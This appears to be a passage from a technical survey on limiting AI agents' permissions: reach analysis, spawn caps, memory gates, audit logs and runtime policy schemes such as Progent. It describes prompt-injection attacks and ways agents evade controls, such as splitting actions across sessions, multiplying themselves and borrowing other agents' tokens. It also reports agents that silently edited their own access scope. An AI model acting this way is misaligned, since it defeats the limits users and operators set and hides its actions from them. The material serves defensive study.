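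A review that checks each permission separately could easily miss one combination in the example. A requesting agent writes evidence to a queue, and a deciding agent reads that queue before it approves releasing a resource to the requester. The approval is supposed to control the requester, but the requester can influence that approval through the evidence.

The check overstates the danger by design, since an arrow means only that influence is possible. Parisel illustrates it on an invented company and does not measure how many false alarms it would raise at a real one. The threshold can also hide real links. In the same example, the deciding agent can write to something the requester reads, but the graph omits this link because its distance is only about 0.014. A threshold of zero keeps every link and gives a more reliable bound, but a company with 50 agents could then have to approve up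 to 2,450 arrows (50 × 49).

### Memory and scheduled runs

An agent can also split a sequence of actions across sessions to get past rules that would block it within one. Muruaga's tests included an agent that read data in one session and sent it in another, and the rules allowed both actions because each session had its own history. Ending a session therefore clears the record that would have blocked sending the data, but any notes the agent saved remain.

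In the coding agent that Takashita examined, six of the ten kinds of effect could outlast a context reset: committing to the code repository, changing an outside service, publishing, sending a message, scheduling a run and starting another agent. Removing the tools that reach the network would leave all six possible. The list comes from the same inventory, and Takashita did not observe a reset.

Stored material can also affect what a later session does without anyone deciding that it should. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) give the examples of a saved preference that fills in a tool's default arguments and a saved credential that still works long after the user meant it to lapse. Their survey of 435 works found more research on storing and retrieving such material than on controlling or withdrawing it. Among other things, they want systems to ensure that the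 scope of stored material never expands.

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) places a gate between memory and sensitive tools. A separate model with no tools searches the untrusted memory, and the main agent receives only a reference to what it finds, not the text. Before a remembered value can reach a sensitive tool, the gate displays the exact value, and a person or a verifying model must accept it. A machine-checked proof in Lean 4 shows that every argument to a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or accepted for that tool. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark that plants an attack in one session and triggers it in a later one, no attack succeeded with the verifiers tested.

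The proof assumes that whatever passes the gate is trustworthy, so it does not cover a user who accepts a bad value. Accepted values also stay accepted. If a user accepts a payment of $50 to a florist and another of $5,000 to a landlord, the agent can later pay the florist $5,000 without asking again, because the user has already accepted both that recipient and that amount for the payment tool. Tying each amount to its recipient requires a separate rule.

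Scheduled runs need a rule about time. Suppose the finance chief asks for a payroll summary every Monday, and on Wednesday an administrator withdraws the agent's access to payroll. If the scheduler saved a token when the finance chief set up the task, next Monday's run may still work. A safer scheduler saves only the task and the name of the person who requested it, and requests a new credential each time. The run's allowance should then satisfy

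C(run) ⊆ C(when scheduled) ∩ C(when it runs).

The first set prevents an old task from gaining access when its owner is promoted, and the second removes access that has since been withdrawn. An expiry date is also useful, because runs that can schedule their own successors may otherwise continue indefinitely.

### Agents that start more agents

Attenuation limits what each new agent can access but not how many agents there are. *AuthorityLens* found that a child agent may have the same authority as its parent. A limit of 100 emails per agent therefore allows 1,000 agents to send 100,000 emails.

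Takashita models this growth as a branching process, a standard way to study family lines and epidemics. Each agent makes b attempts to start another, and the software approves each attempt with probability p. On average, each agent then has bp children, and generation n has (bp)ⁿ agents. If bp is at most 1, the population is certain to die out, except in the trivial case where every agent has exactly one child. If bp exceeds 1, the population has some chance of growing without limit.

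With b = 8, growth becomes possible once the approval rate passes 1/8, or 12.5%. Even a reviewer who refuses 85% of requests allows an average of 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 children per agent, which is enough for the population to grow. Takashita simulated the process and counted a population as having escaped when it reached 100,000 agents. No population escaped at an average of 0.9 children per agent, which is an approval rate of about 11%. At 1.1 children, or about 14%, 21% escaped, close to the theoretical prediction of 20%.

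A fixed budget for the total number of activations limits the population at any approval rate. With an average of two children per agent, 90% of populations escaped when nothing limited them. With a cap of 4,096 activations, none did, because 4,096 activations can't produce 100,000 agents. The cap can be as low as the task allows, so a task that needs 20 agents can have a cap of 20. All the agents have to draw on one counter that none of them can alter, and scheduled runs have to count as well, or an agent could avoid the cap by scheduling the next batch for later.

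The threshold of 1/b assumes that approvals are independent, which real ones may not be. Takashita notes that software that remembers its refusals would break this assumption. Careless approval would break it more dangerously. Suppose a reviewer refuses everything on nine days out of ten and approves everything on the tenth. The average approval rate is 10%, so bp is 0.8 and the model predicts that every population dies out. But on the tenth day each agent starts eight more, and the fourth generation alone has 8⁴ = 4,096 agents. A cap of 20 activations would stop that population at 20.

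## Measuring the gap before and after deployment

New tools, delegates and scheduled runs can give an agent access that whoever configured it never considered. An operator can look for this access by calculating what the agent can reach before deployment and by recording what it accesses afterwards, since each method can catch what the other misses.

### Six steps and what they compare

1. List the resources in the deployment and the effects the agent could have on them. Include stored credentials, since a forgotten token can open further resources.
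2. Calculate the reach from the tools' code and from what the credentials and any sandbox permit. Call the result R′, because it may differ from the true reach R.
3. Compare R′ with the configured allowance C. Write C down first, because after seeing R′ it is tempting to decide that everything in it was intended.
4. Run the agent on ordinary tasks and under attack.
5. Log the realised access A below the agent, for example in the database, the operating system or a network proxy, where the agent can't edit the record.
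6. Compare A with C, with R′ and with the task need T.

The coding assistant with the classic GitHub token has 40 tools and 30 repositories, and the token permits all 1,200 tool-repository pairs. If its user wants it to read all 30 repositories but write to only one, C contains 24 × 30 + 16 = 736 pairs, because 24 of the tools do not write and 16 do. In a month of work the agent uses 37 pairs. Two of them are merges in repositories the user wanted it only to read, and the month's tasks needed 30 of the other 35. A quarterly release outside that month will need 12 more, so T for the agent's whole job contains 42 pairs.

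| Comparison | Pairs in the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| R′ \ C | 464 | Excess reach, whether or not the agent uses it |
| A \ C | 2 | Excess reach that the agent has used |
| A \ R′ | 0 | Routes that the calculation missed |
| A \ T | 7 | Access that no task needed |
| C \ T | 694 | Unused allowance |
| C \ A | 701 | Allowance that the agent has not exercised so far |

The log reveals 2 of the 464 surplus pairs, and would have revealed none if the agent had merged nothing. But the log can expose mistakes in the calculation. Because A is always a subset of R, any pair in A that is missing from R′ proves that R′ is incomplete.

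Operators rarely know T exactly, so they tend to estimate the unused allowance as C \ A. In the example the two numbers are close, but revoking all 701 pairs would still block the quarterly release and leave the agent with five permissions it used but did not need.

### Tracing what code can reach

Takashita shows how the second and third steps can work for ordinary program code. The trading application in that study came with a document listing things its AI component must never do, such as placing an order. The original test searched the component's source file for forbidden names. One of them, "place_order", appeared nowhere in the program. The functions that placed and sold orders had names that were not on the list.

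Takashita replaced the search with a map and a checker. The map lists the dangerous functions, the entry points for untrusted input, and which of those functions each entry point may reach. The checker works out which functions call which others and follows every path from each entry point. If a path reaches a dangerous function that the map does not allow for that entry point, the check fails. In effect, the checker computes R′ \ C for the program.

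This checker caught all eight planted violations, while the search for names caught two. The search succeeded only where a forbidden name appeared word for word in the file it read. It missed a direct call to the order function because its list had the wrong name for that function. It also missed a direct write to the file that records the simulated account, which involved no trading function.

The first draft of the map barred the AI from changing settings by forbidding the function that writes data files. Four of the five entry points failed because the AI saves its own activity log with the same function. Takashita then distinguished the function's uses by destination file. The checker now won't run if the code contains a destination that the map omits, so a new file can't be overlooked. The map also exposed an error in the safety document, which stated that the AI never bought without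 approval. A monitoring component did so by design, though only on the simulated account.

The second program was a note-taking application that offers 38 functions to its user interface. Of these, 11 could reach something dangerous, but the checker at first found only 3. The program's parts exchange messages in two ways, and the checker followed only one. It also did not recognise system modules whose names began with "node:". After Takashita fixed both faults, the checker found all 11 functions, all of them intentional, and caught two newly planted violations. The figure of 11 comes from the repaired checker, so a third program might reveal further gaps.

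Even on the trading application, the checker could not trace about 70% of the calls in the Python code. Takashita found that nearly all of these were harmless built-in operations, but three were genuine blind spots that read an account balance. Takashita wrote both the checker and the planted violations, so the checker's detection rate of 8 out of 8 is not one to expect on unfamiliar code.

### Auditing tool servers

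An operator who connects a third-party MCP server has to assess code they did not write. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a tool that does this with static and dynamic analysis. The static analysis searches source code and tool descriptions for suspicious patterns, such as a call that starts another program. The dynamic analysis runs the server in a container, sends it malicious arguments, and uses a monitor in the operating system's kernel to record the resulting commands, file operations and network connections.

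They tried both analyses on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static analysis flagged the two written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript. The dynamic analysis flagged all nine.

The static analysis missed the seven servers because it does not support JavaScript. It still gave each one a risk score of 0.0, the score a harmless server might get. An audit should report code it can't analyse as unknown, because an operator who sees a zero may install the server.

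The dynamic result is also less impressive than it looks. The test included no harmless servers, so a tool that flagged everything would have done equally well. Five of the JavaScript servers scored the same, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to a name chosen to imitate another server's. This suggests that the monitor was responding to something the servers shared, perhaps the way they start up, rather than to their individual flaws.

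The two kinds of analysis also err in different directions. Running a server reveals only the effects that the test inputs trigger, so it will miss a function that deletes files on the last day of the month. Tracing every possible path includes that function even if no test reaches it, along with some paths that can never occur. If the tracing is complete, then

effects seen in tests ⊆ R ⊆ R′.

Searching for patterns gives neither bound, because it can flag code that never runs and miss a dangerous call written in an unusual way. Huang and colleagues' tool flagged 367 (74.7%) of 491 samples from MCPTox, a collection of attacks hidden in tool descriptions. They report 100% detection among samples with explicit indicators of a capability, which is to be expected because the tool works by matching those indicators.

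*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed the code of 2,562 applications from an online MCP directory and counted how many contained calls to each of four kinds of resource.

| Resource | Applications | Share of 2,562 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System, such as starting processes or changing environment settings | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | 613 | 24% |
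| Memory, such as sharing it between processes | 25 | 1% |

A tool may need some of the access that Li and colleagues describe as a threat. A weather tool, for example, can't fetch a forecast without using the network. The survey measures part of R and has no C or T to compare it with, so it can't show how many applications have more access than they should. It does show that an operator should expect an unfamiliar server to be able to do a lot on the machine where it runs.

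They also report that developer tools make the most high-risk calls, 626 in total. However, the counts for the four resource types in that category add up to 824. The figures would make sense if they counted applications rather than calls, since one application can use several kinds of resource. In that case, developer tools may come first only because there are more of them.

### Recording what the agent did

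Once the agent is running, the comparisons depend on an accurate A, and the agent's own account is a poor source for it. In the hotel experiment, Baig and colleagues judged every trial from the server's log, where they found the 12 agents that had tampered with their session's scope without telling the user.

Even with that log, their first detector found only five of the 12. It looked for agents that had used a different scope file than the one they were given, so it missed the seven that had edited the original file. Checking which hotel was in scope at each call found all 12. A log should therefore record both which credential an agent used and what that credential permitted at the time.

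A log can also record a call under the wrong agent. The test software kept the session files of all trials in one folder, and some agents used a neighbouring trial's file, so the server recorded their calls under that trial. In one trial, Claude appeared to have obeyed an injected instruction when a different agent had made the call. Baig and colleagues identified such records by their timestamps, since all the genuine calls in a trial fell within a few minutes of one another.

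They argue that most production logs would make the same mistake, because these logs attribute an action to whoever the credential names. Suppose the payroll agent finds the newsletter agent's token in a shared folder and uses it to email outsiders. The log then shows too little access for the payroll agent and too much for the newsletter agent, and the operator may restrict the wrong one. A token that names both the user and the agent doesn't help if another agent has taken it. A better record also includes the process or machine that sent the request and a run identifier that the software starting the agent assigns and the agent cannot change.

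The log also has to be detailed enough to identify pairs. The audit trail in Baig and colleagues' system lists the tables that a query touched but not the filters it applied. If the manager's account covers 40 hotels and the agent queries the wrong one, the entry looks the same as for the right one. An absence of refused calls also doesn't show that an agent never tried to exceed its task. In the MCP version of the experiment, a valid call without the hotel argument could not specify another hotel, so the log could not record an attempt.

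### How much permission goes unused

Parkinson and colleagues cite three figures as evidence that least privilege is rare in practice: cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, 99.8% of about 447,000 GitHub workflows had too much access, and 6 of 11 models chose over-privileged tools in more than 30% of cases. In their original sources, the figures measure three different things.

The 1% comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which draws on more than 500 risk assessments. It compares the permissions an identity (a person or a piece of software) holds with those it has used, so it measures C \ A. The major cloud platforms offered over 40,000 permissions, so an administrator who held them all and used 400 would be at 1%. More than half of the identities were administrators of this kind.

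Over 60% of the identities had used none of their permissions in 90 days. Microsoft does not explain how it calculated the average, but if it counted every inactive identity as zero, the active ones used at least 2.5% of theirs on average. The percentage also depends on how many permissions exist. When a cloud provider adds a service, an administrator with full access gains permissions that nobody chose to grant, and the share in use falls. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) later found that 2% of 51,000 permissions were used. Microsoft sold a product to address this problem, and the companies it assessed may not be typical. Still, the average would have to be wrong by a huge margin to change the conclusion that most cloud permissions go unused.

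The GitHub figure comes from Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*. A workflow is a set of automated jobs, such as building and testing a program whenever somebody changes its code. Of 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories, 99.8% could write to the repository as well as read it. Koishybayev and colleagues hold that workflows should generally not change code, which amounts to assuming the same T for nearly every workflow. Some jobs do need to write, such as one that commits a new version number, so the share of workflows with more access than their tasks required may be lower than 99.8%.

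GitHub gave workflows write access by default at the time, so the figure mostly reflects how rarely people changed the setting. GitLab's equivalent service did not allow writing to the code unless a developer set it up. The figure is also a percentage of workflows, while Microsoft's is a percentage of permissions, so a workflow that uses nine of its ten permissions counts as over-privileged just as one that uses none does.

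Neither study is about AI agents. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents and measured something closer to A \ T, the access an agent uses without needing it. Each of its 544 scenarios offered three low-privilege tools and three high-privilege ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that any of the six could complete the task alone. During the test, calls to the low-privilege tools met temporary faults such as connection errors. An agent failed a scenario if it used a high-privilege tool within five turns while a low-privilege one remained untried.

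Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, failed 64.9% of the scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 each failed fewer than 10%. These rates reflect both an agent's first choice of tool and its reaction to tool failures. GPT-5.2 started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one low-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. An agent whose tools rarely fail might therefore do much better than these rates suggest.

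*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) later used the same scenarios on eight models to test whether agents chose better when tool descriptions included each tool's privilege level. This information lowered the rate of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, about half, while irrelevant information in the same format did not. On most models, it mainly delayed the switch to a high-privilege tool until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones. With an added instruction to use the least privilege, the best configuration completed 51.1% of scenarios without a high-privilege tool, up from 18.8%.

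### What a clean test shows

Suppose the log is accurate and A \ C is empty after n runs. The observed breach rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. An agent that breaches its allowance in 5% of runs has an 18% chance of completing 33 runs without a breach.

The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for rates, gives an upper bound. At the 95% level, it contains every rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from p itself. If the observed rate is zero, this means

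p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides, dividing by p and rearranging gives

p ≤ 3.84/(n + 3.84),

where 3.84 is 1.96 squared.

| Runs without a breach | 95% upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 20% |
| 33 | 10% |
| 100 | 3.7% |
| 380 | 1% |
| 3,800 | 0.1% |
| 38,000 | 0.01% |

For large n, lowering the bound by another factor of ten takes ten times as many runs. Whether a bound is low enough depends on how often the agent runs. At 10,000 runs a month, a breach rate of 0.1% means ten breaches a month.

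The second row of the table matches the 33 hotel trials with a standing instruction, but its 10% bound applies to a mixture of models. The separate bounds are about 18% for Claude Opus 5 and 20% for the three GPT-5.6 models together. An operator who uses only one of these models should use the weaker bound for that model.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that later use will resemble them. Running one prompt 3,800 times tests that prompt thoroughly but provides little evidence about others. Attackers make the second assumption less likely to hold, because they look for whatever the tests left out. When the tool had a hotel argument, GPT-5.4-mini ignored an instruction hidden in a guest's record in all 18 trials, which gives an upper bound of 18% on that attack's success rate. Another simple attack, a fake system directive, succeeded in all 18 of its trials, so the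 18% bound would have misled anyone who tested only the hidden instruction.

The rate also depends on the model. Neither attack succeeded on the newer GPT-5.6 models, but a provider's next release could do worse, and the old tests would not reveal it.

A run is also evidence about the model only if the model could have caused a breach. When Baig and colleagues compared how well models resist attack, they therefore left out the trials where the server would have refused the request anyway. Including those trials would have lowered the apparent breach rate without making any model safer. An operator who relies on the model not to cause a breach has to test it without the server's protection, and repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the tools change. If each test takes 3,800 runs, removing the permission may be less work.

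## Narrowing permissions while the agent works

If the operator revoked every permission the coding assistant left unused during the month, that would block the quarterly release. The operator can instead keep the configured allowance C as an outer bound and give each session a smaller allowance that fits its task.

### A smaller allowance inside the outer bound

Let Cₛ be the allowance for one session. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, start from the rule that a session's policy may never permit more than the static policy:

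Cₛ ⊆ C

If the enforcement points apply both sets to every call, and the conditions of the two-tool proof hold, then A ⊆ Cₛ ⊆ C. A badly chosen Cₛ can't let the agent reach anything outside C, but it can leave access the task doesn't need or remove access the task does need. The kind of error depends on who or what chooses Cₛ.

| Who or what chooses | If Cₛ is too broad | If Cₛ is too narrow |
|---|---|---|
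| A model that interprets the user's request | An injected call can pass as part of the request | The system refuses useful calls or asks the user to clarify |
| A classifier that reads the task before the agent starts | The agent holds an unneeded credential throughout the task | The task fails, or someone has to grant more |
| The user | The grant may outlast the task | The agent keeps asking, and the user may stop reading the requests |

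Zhu and Wang take the first approach. Their gateway turns the user's request into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the actions, resources and limits that the request justifies. Suppose the agent's credential permits reading records and exporting them in bulk, and the user asks for a summary of this period's records. The gateway removes the export tool from the model's list of tools and refuses an export call if the model makes one anyway. Only the user's message can justify an action, so an attachment containing an instruction to export everything should not affect the certificate.

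The gateway also checks each call's arguments. If the user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the certificate does not cover a call that creates one of 2,350. Some requests need more than one certificate. To find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks, the agent first gets a certificate for reading, and gets one for deletion only after the user has chosen a record.

The gateway's design guarantees that Cₛ stays inside C. Keeping the agent within the request also requires a certificate no broader than the request and a sound estimate of each call's effects. Zhu and Wang tested three open-weight models on writing certificates. The models identified the kind of action in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact resource limits in only 18% to 58%.

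In a further test, the same models wrote the certificates and planned the calls. The gateway accepted calls that went beyond the request in 40 of 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request. In 24 of the 40, the model proposed a larger amount than the user had asked for, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to catch it. None of these calls took effect, because the system stored them as drafts for review. This protection came mostly from the layer beneath the certificates, which turns risky writes into drafts. In a separate test of 176 tasks, that layer prevented every unsafe execution without certificates.

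The system completed none of the 108 legitimate requests outright and produced a reviewable draft for 36. Most of the failures came from the models, which wrote malformed calls in 67 trials. Zhu and Wang also rescored the stored results with a stricter check on limits, which would have refused all 40 excessive calls but also reduced the useful drafts from 36 to 15.

### Predicting what a task needs

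A classifier can choose the permissions before the agent reads anything an attacker may have written. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposed granting a permission only if the department's role allows it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids the resulting combination of permissions. Noyan also published 600 invented office tasks from six departments, each labelled with the minimum set of permissions it needs out of 15.

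*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan's follow-up from September 2026, trains the small language model RoBERTa-large on 500 of these tasks and tests it on the other 100. Each permission has a weight from 1 to 3 according to its risk, and the weights of all 15 permissions add up to 31. The remaining weights in the table below are calculated from the reported reductions.

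| What limits the agent | Average weight left (of 31) | Share removed | Tasks missing a permission they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Department's role | 22.4 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 4.9 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 4.9 | 84.4% | 23% |

The share removed is misleading on its own, because a system that granted nothing would score 100%. A more informative result is that only about 0.5 of the 4.9 left was unnecessary, so the classifier rarely grants too much. But with both limits in place, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked something they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system should block something necessary in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions.

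With six examples to follow, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, left 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, compared with 21% for RoBERTa at comparable settings. But it gave 42% of tasks at least one permission they didn't need, compared with 23% for RoBERTa.

In this test, the department limit adds only 0.2 points to the classifier, and those come from removing two permissions that tasks needed. The limit is still worth keeping as an outer bound, because an attacker who can influence the task description can make the classifier grant whatever that description seems to require, but the department limit will still apply.

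A better classifier would not fix every mistake. The permission "database_read", which accounts for 34% of the weighted excess, covers both harmless and sensitive tables, so any classifier has to grant access to both or neither. Splitting it into several permissions would let the system grant access to only the harmless tables.

### Forbidden pairs, held or used

The third part of Noyan's design handles combinations of permissions. For example, an agent that can read uploaded files and make web requests could send a confidential file to a stranger. When an agent would hold both permissions, a rule removes the permission to make web requests. Two other rules treat reading a database as incompatible with making web requests and with sending email outside the company, except in departments whose work requires the combination.

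The rules had no effect when they ran after the RoBERTa classifier, because the classifier had already left out one half of each pair. They were therefore also tested without the classifier, on everything each department's role allows. There they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, and they blocked many legitimate tasks.

| Department | Tasks | Blocked | Share |
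|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Security | 90 | 20 | 22% |
| Data and analytics | 90 | 28 | 31% |

The data department shows why. Every department may read uploaded files, so every agent there held both halves of the first pair, and the rule removed web requests from all of them. This blocked 28 tasks that needed a web request but didn't need to read an uploaded file. Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks never use both halves of the pair that blocked them.

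A rule that acts at run time can wait until the agent tries to use the second half. Let H be the permissions the agent holds and A those it has used. For a forbidden pair {p, q}, the two versions intervene when

in advance: {p, q} ⊆ H

at run time: {p, q} ⊆ A ∪ {the permission the agent now wants to use}

Everything the agent uses comes from H, so the run-time rule intervenes only where the advance rule would. According to the task labels, the run-time rule would have let 56 of the 57 tasks finish. But nobody has run an agent under it on these tasks, and a real agent might use permissions missing from a task's label or look for another route after a refusal. Muruaga's session rules, which also check for forbidden pairs during a run, lowered the share of tasks completed, so the run-time rule would probably prevent more than one of the 57 tasks from finishing.

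The run-time rule also leaves both credentials in place, so an agent that gets past the monitor can use them together. The evaluation recommends applying the role limit and the classifier before the run, and the pair rules only during it.

### Progent: a policy that changes during the run

A permission chosen before the run can't reflect what the agent learns later. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes after each tool result. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a named tool with particular arguments. Ordinary software checks every call against the list and refuses any that no rule allows.

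In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account.

| What the agent has just read | Proposed change to the policy | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for that one email | Uses this as the first policy |
| The to-do list | Also allow reading recent emails, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack | Asks for approval |
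| The user's Slack name | Allow Slack messages only to that name | Applies the change |
| An email with an injected instruction to forward the inbox | Also allow sending email, if the instruction has fooled the model | Asks for approval |

Progent compares the old policy with the new one using a solver, a program that can decide whether one set of logical conditions implies another. It applies a change automatically if the new policy permits nothing that the old one refused. Counting permitted calls would not be enough, because replacing permission to read email with permission to send it adds a dangerous permission without changing the count.

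On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues report that agents remained about as useful as before, and that only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

The guarantee is that permissions never grow without approval, so the protection it gives depends on the approver. In the example, the legitimate request for Slack access and the injected request for email access both follow from something the agent has read, and somebody has to tell them apart. Progent can send such requests to a person, refuse them all or approve them all. Refusing them all prevents the agent from finishing the to-do list, and approving them all removes the protection because the injected request is approved too.

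*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's hand-written policies as error-prone and its model-written updates as too dependent on prompting. The solver largely addresses the second criticism, because a fooled model can propose a broader policy but can't apply it. The solver doesn't help if the first policy is too broad, because there is no earlier policy to compare it with. An operator can limit that mistake with Progent's general rules, which apply to every task.

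Narrowed permissions must also apply to actions that the system has approved but not yet carried out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose approved order is waiting in a queue when the system lowers the agent's trading limit. The system numbers each change to the agent's authority. The order was approved under number 41 and the current number is 42, so the software that submits orders rejects it. The agent can request approval again under the new limit. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

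### Rules that depend on history

A fixed permission allows bad uses as well as good ones. An agent with permission to read email could summarise meeting notes or look for password-reset links, as Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*. They propose dividing a trust score by a risk score and allowing the action, asking the user or refusing, depending on the result. They also argue that static permissions fail because no algorithm can predict what an arbitrary agent will attempt, but an enforcement point can refuse a call without having predicted it. Measuring trust is harder, especially when an attacker has written part of what the agent read. A record of what the agent has done is cruder than a trust score but easier to check.

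Such records have been part of access control for decades. Java and similar systems let trusted programs run untrusted code, and limited what that code could do by inspecting the call stack, the list of functions that have started but not finished. *History-Based Access Control with Local Policies* (2005) points out that an untrusted function disappears from the stack once it finishes, although trusted code may go on to use its result. For example, an untrusted function could return the name of an important file, and a trusted function could then use its own full rights to delete that file.

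Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, made a program's rights depend on all the code that had run. *History-based access control and secure information flow* summarises the rule: the permissions after some code has run are at most those before. If S(x) is the set of rights that code x deserves, then

Pₙ = Pₙ₋₁ ∩ S(xₙ).

Text that an agent reads can act like code, because the model may follow instructions in it. Suppose an operator decides that public web pages may influence the agent's answers but not its email. Once the agent reads any public page, even a harmless one, it loses permission to send email for the rest of the session. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann noted this drawback in ordinary programs, where history-based control is safe but may block properly authorised code.

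Meta's Agents Rule of Two is less restrictive. As Parkinson and colleagues describe it, a session may combine any two of untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that can communicate outside or change something, but not all three. An agent that has read a public page can still send email until it also reads private data. The rule targets thefts like the one Milanta and Beurer-Kellner reported, which combined all three.

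The rule permits other kinds of harm. An agent that reads public bug reports and can change code has only two of the three properties, so the rule allows it, even though an injected instruction could make it damage the code. The payroll agent also has only two if it reads salaries and posts in a channel but reads nothing from outsiders, and it could still post a salary by mistake.

### Elastic least privilege

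In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a scheme that keeps the Rule of Two as a fixed limit and charges the agent for extra permissions inside it. They call it elastic least privilege, and it has five parts:

- The baseline is the small set of permissions the agent always holds.
- The envelope is the most it may hold without a change of policy, so it plays the part of C.
- The ceiling is a list of operations and combinations that the agent may never have, such as deleting a repository or breaking the Rule of Two.
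- A lease is a temporary grant of a permission from the envelope. In the worked example, a lease lasts at most 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.
- The budget pays for leases. It holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 a minute.

The issuer, the software that grants credentials, takes back all leased permissions when the budget runs out. Each permission has a weight, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The cost per minute is

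1/(1 − f) × the sum of (weight × repetition factor) over all leased permissions.

Here f is the share of a forbidden combination that the session would have reached if the issuer granted the request. With one of the three properties, f is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, the multiplier is 3. With all three, the multiplier would be infinite, and the issuer refuses the request whatever the budget. The repetition factor starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time.

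Suppose the coding assistant has to fix a broken build in a public repository. Its baseline lets it read public issues, which are untrusted input, so f is already 1/3. Reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access brings in a second property, which doubles the rate for reading to 3 and brings the total for reading and writing to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12.

If the agent reads for six minutes, then asks for write access and gives everything back six minutes later, it pays

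6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units.

The second rate is 14 rather than 12 because the repetition factor has risen slightly. Taking both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would use 240 units of the agent's budget. The agent therefore uses less of its budget if it investigates first and gives up write access as soon as it has finished.

The second example is an attack in which an injected instruction makes the agent request one of the user's 48 private repositories every minute and then try to publish what it has read. The agent gets access to eight before the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The ceiling blocks publication both while the agent can read the repositories and after it has lost access, because the session's properties last until the software discards the context.

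The ceiling prevents the theft here, and the budget only limits what the agent reads. That limit is weaker than the example suggests, because leases cost money by the minute and copying a repository may take seconds. Under the same settings, an agent that ended each lease after one minute could read about 40 of the 48 repositories before its budget ran short. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the budget bounds exposure rather than harm.

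The scheme is a proposal without experiments, and the example comes from a short simulation with settings chosen to make the behaviour easy to see. The main open question is whether agents would respond to prices. Earlier schemes of this kind were for employees, who had a reason to save their budgets because running out could lead to an audit, which an agent does not fear. The closest evidence is the experiment in which privilege labels on tools improved agents' choices, but those labels were not tied to a budget.

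Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing four conditions: no information about privilege, an instruction to use as little privilege as possible, visible prices, and visible prices with an enforced budget. If visible prices worked as well without the enforced budget, developers could get much of the benefit just by showing the agent the prices. The scheme also creates new problems. An attacker could drain the budget to block legitimate work, and the owner would have to grant an exception before the agent could copy private code into a public repository, even if the owner had requested the copy.

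### What approval prompts achieve

Progent and elastic least privilege both rely on a person when an agent needs more than its policy or budget allows. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure is consistent with both careful and careless reviewing, though people often read it as proof that users don't pay attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful. A careful user might refuse those 10 and another 60 that seem unnecessary. A user who clicks without reading might approve 93% at random, including about nine of the harmful ones. Both approve 930 requests, and only the approval rate for harmful requests, which the 93% figure doesn't include, would distinguish them.

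People also make mistakes when they set permissions in advance. Wu and colleagues had 205 participants tell an imagined assistant which data it could share in situations involving health, money, entertainment and other matters. Many gave it too much access or too little. The researchers then built a model that predicts a user's decisions from that user's earlier ones and from the choices of similar people. Its predictions matched the user's decisions 85.1% of the time, and 66.9% of the time when it had none of that user's earlier decisions.

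An accuracy of 85.1% is low for a task with many decisions. If a task needs ten decisions and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.851¹⁰, or about 20%. When the model made only the predictions it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, which gives a 56% chance for ten decisions. Even a perfect predictor would copy its user's mistakes, including any tendency to grant too much.

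In commercial products, the user's choice can be less clear than it looks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* examined five agents in May and June 2026.

| Agent | What the user can control | Problem found |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approves every action that has a permission setting | No way to approve in advance |
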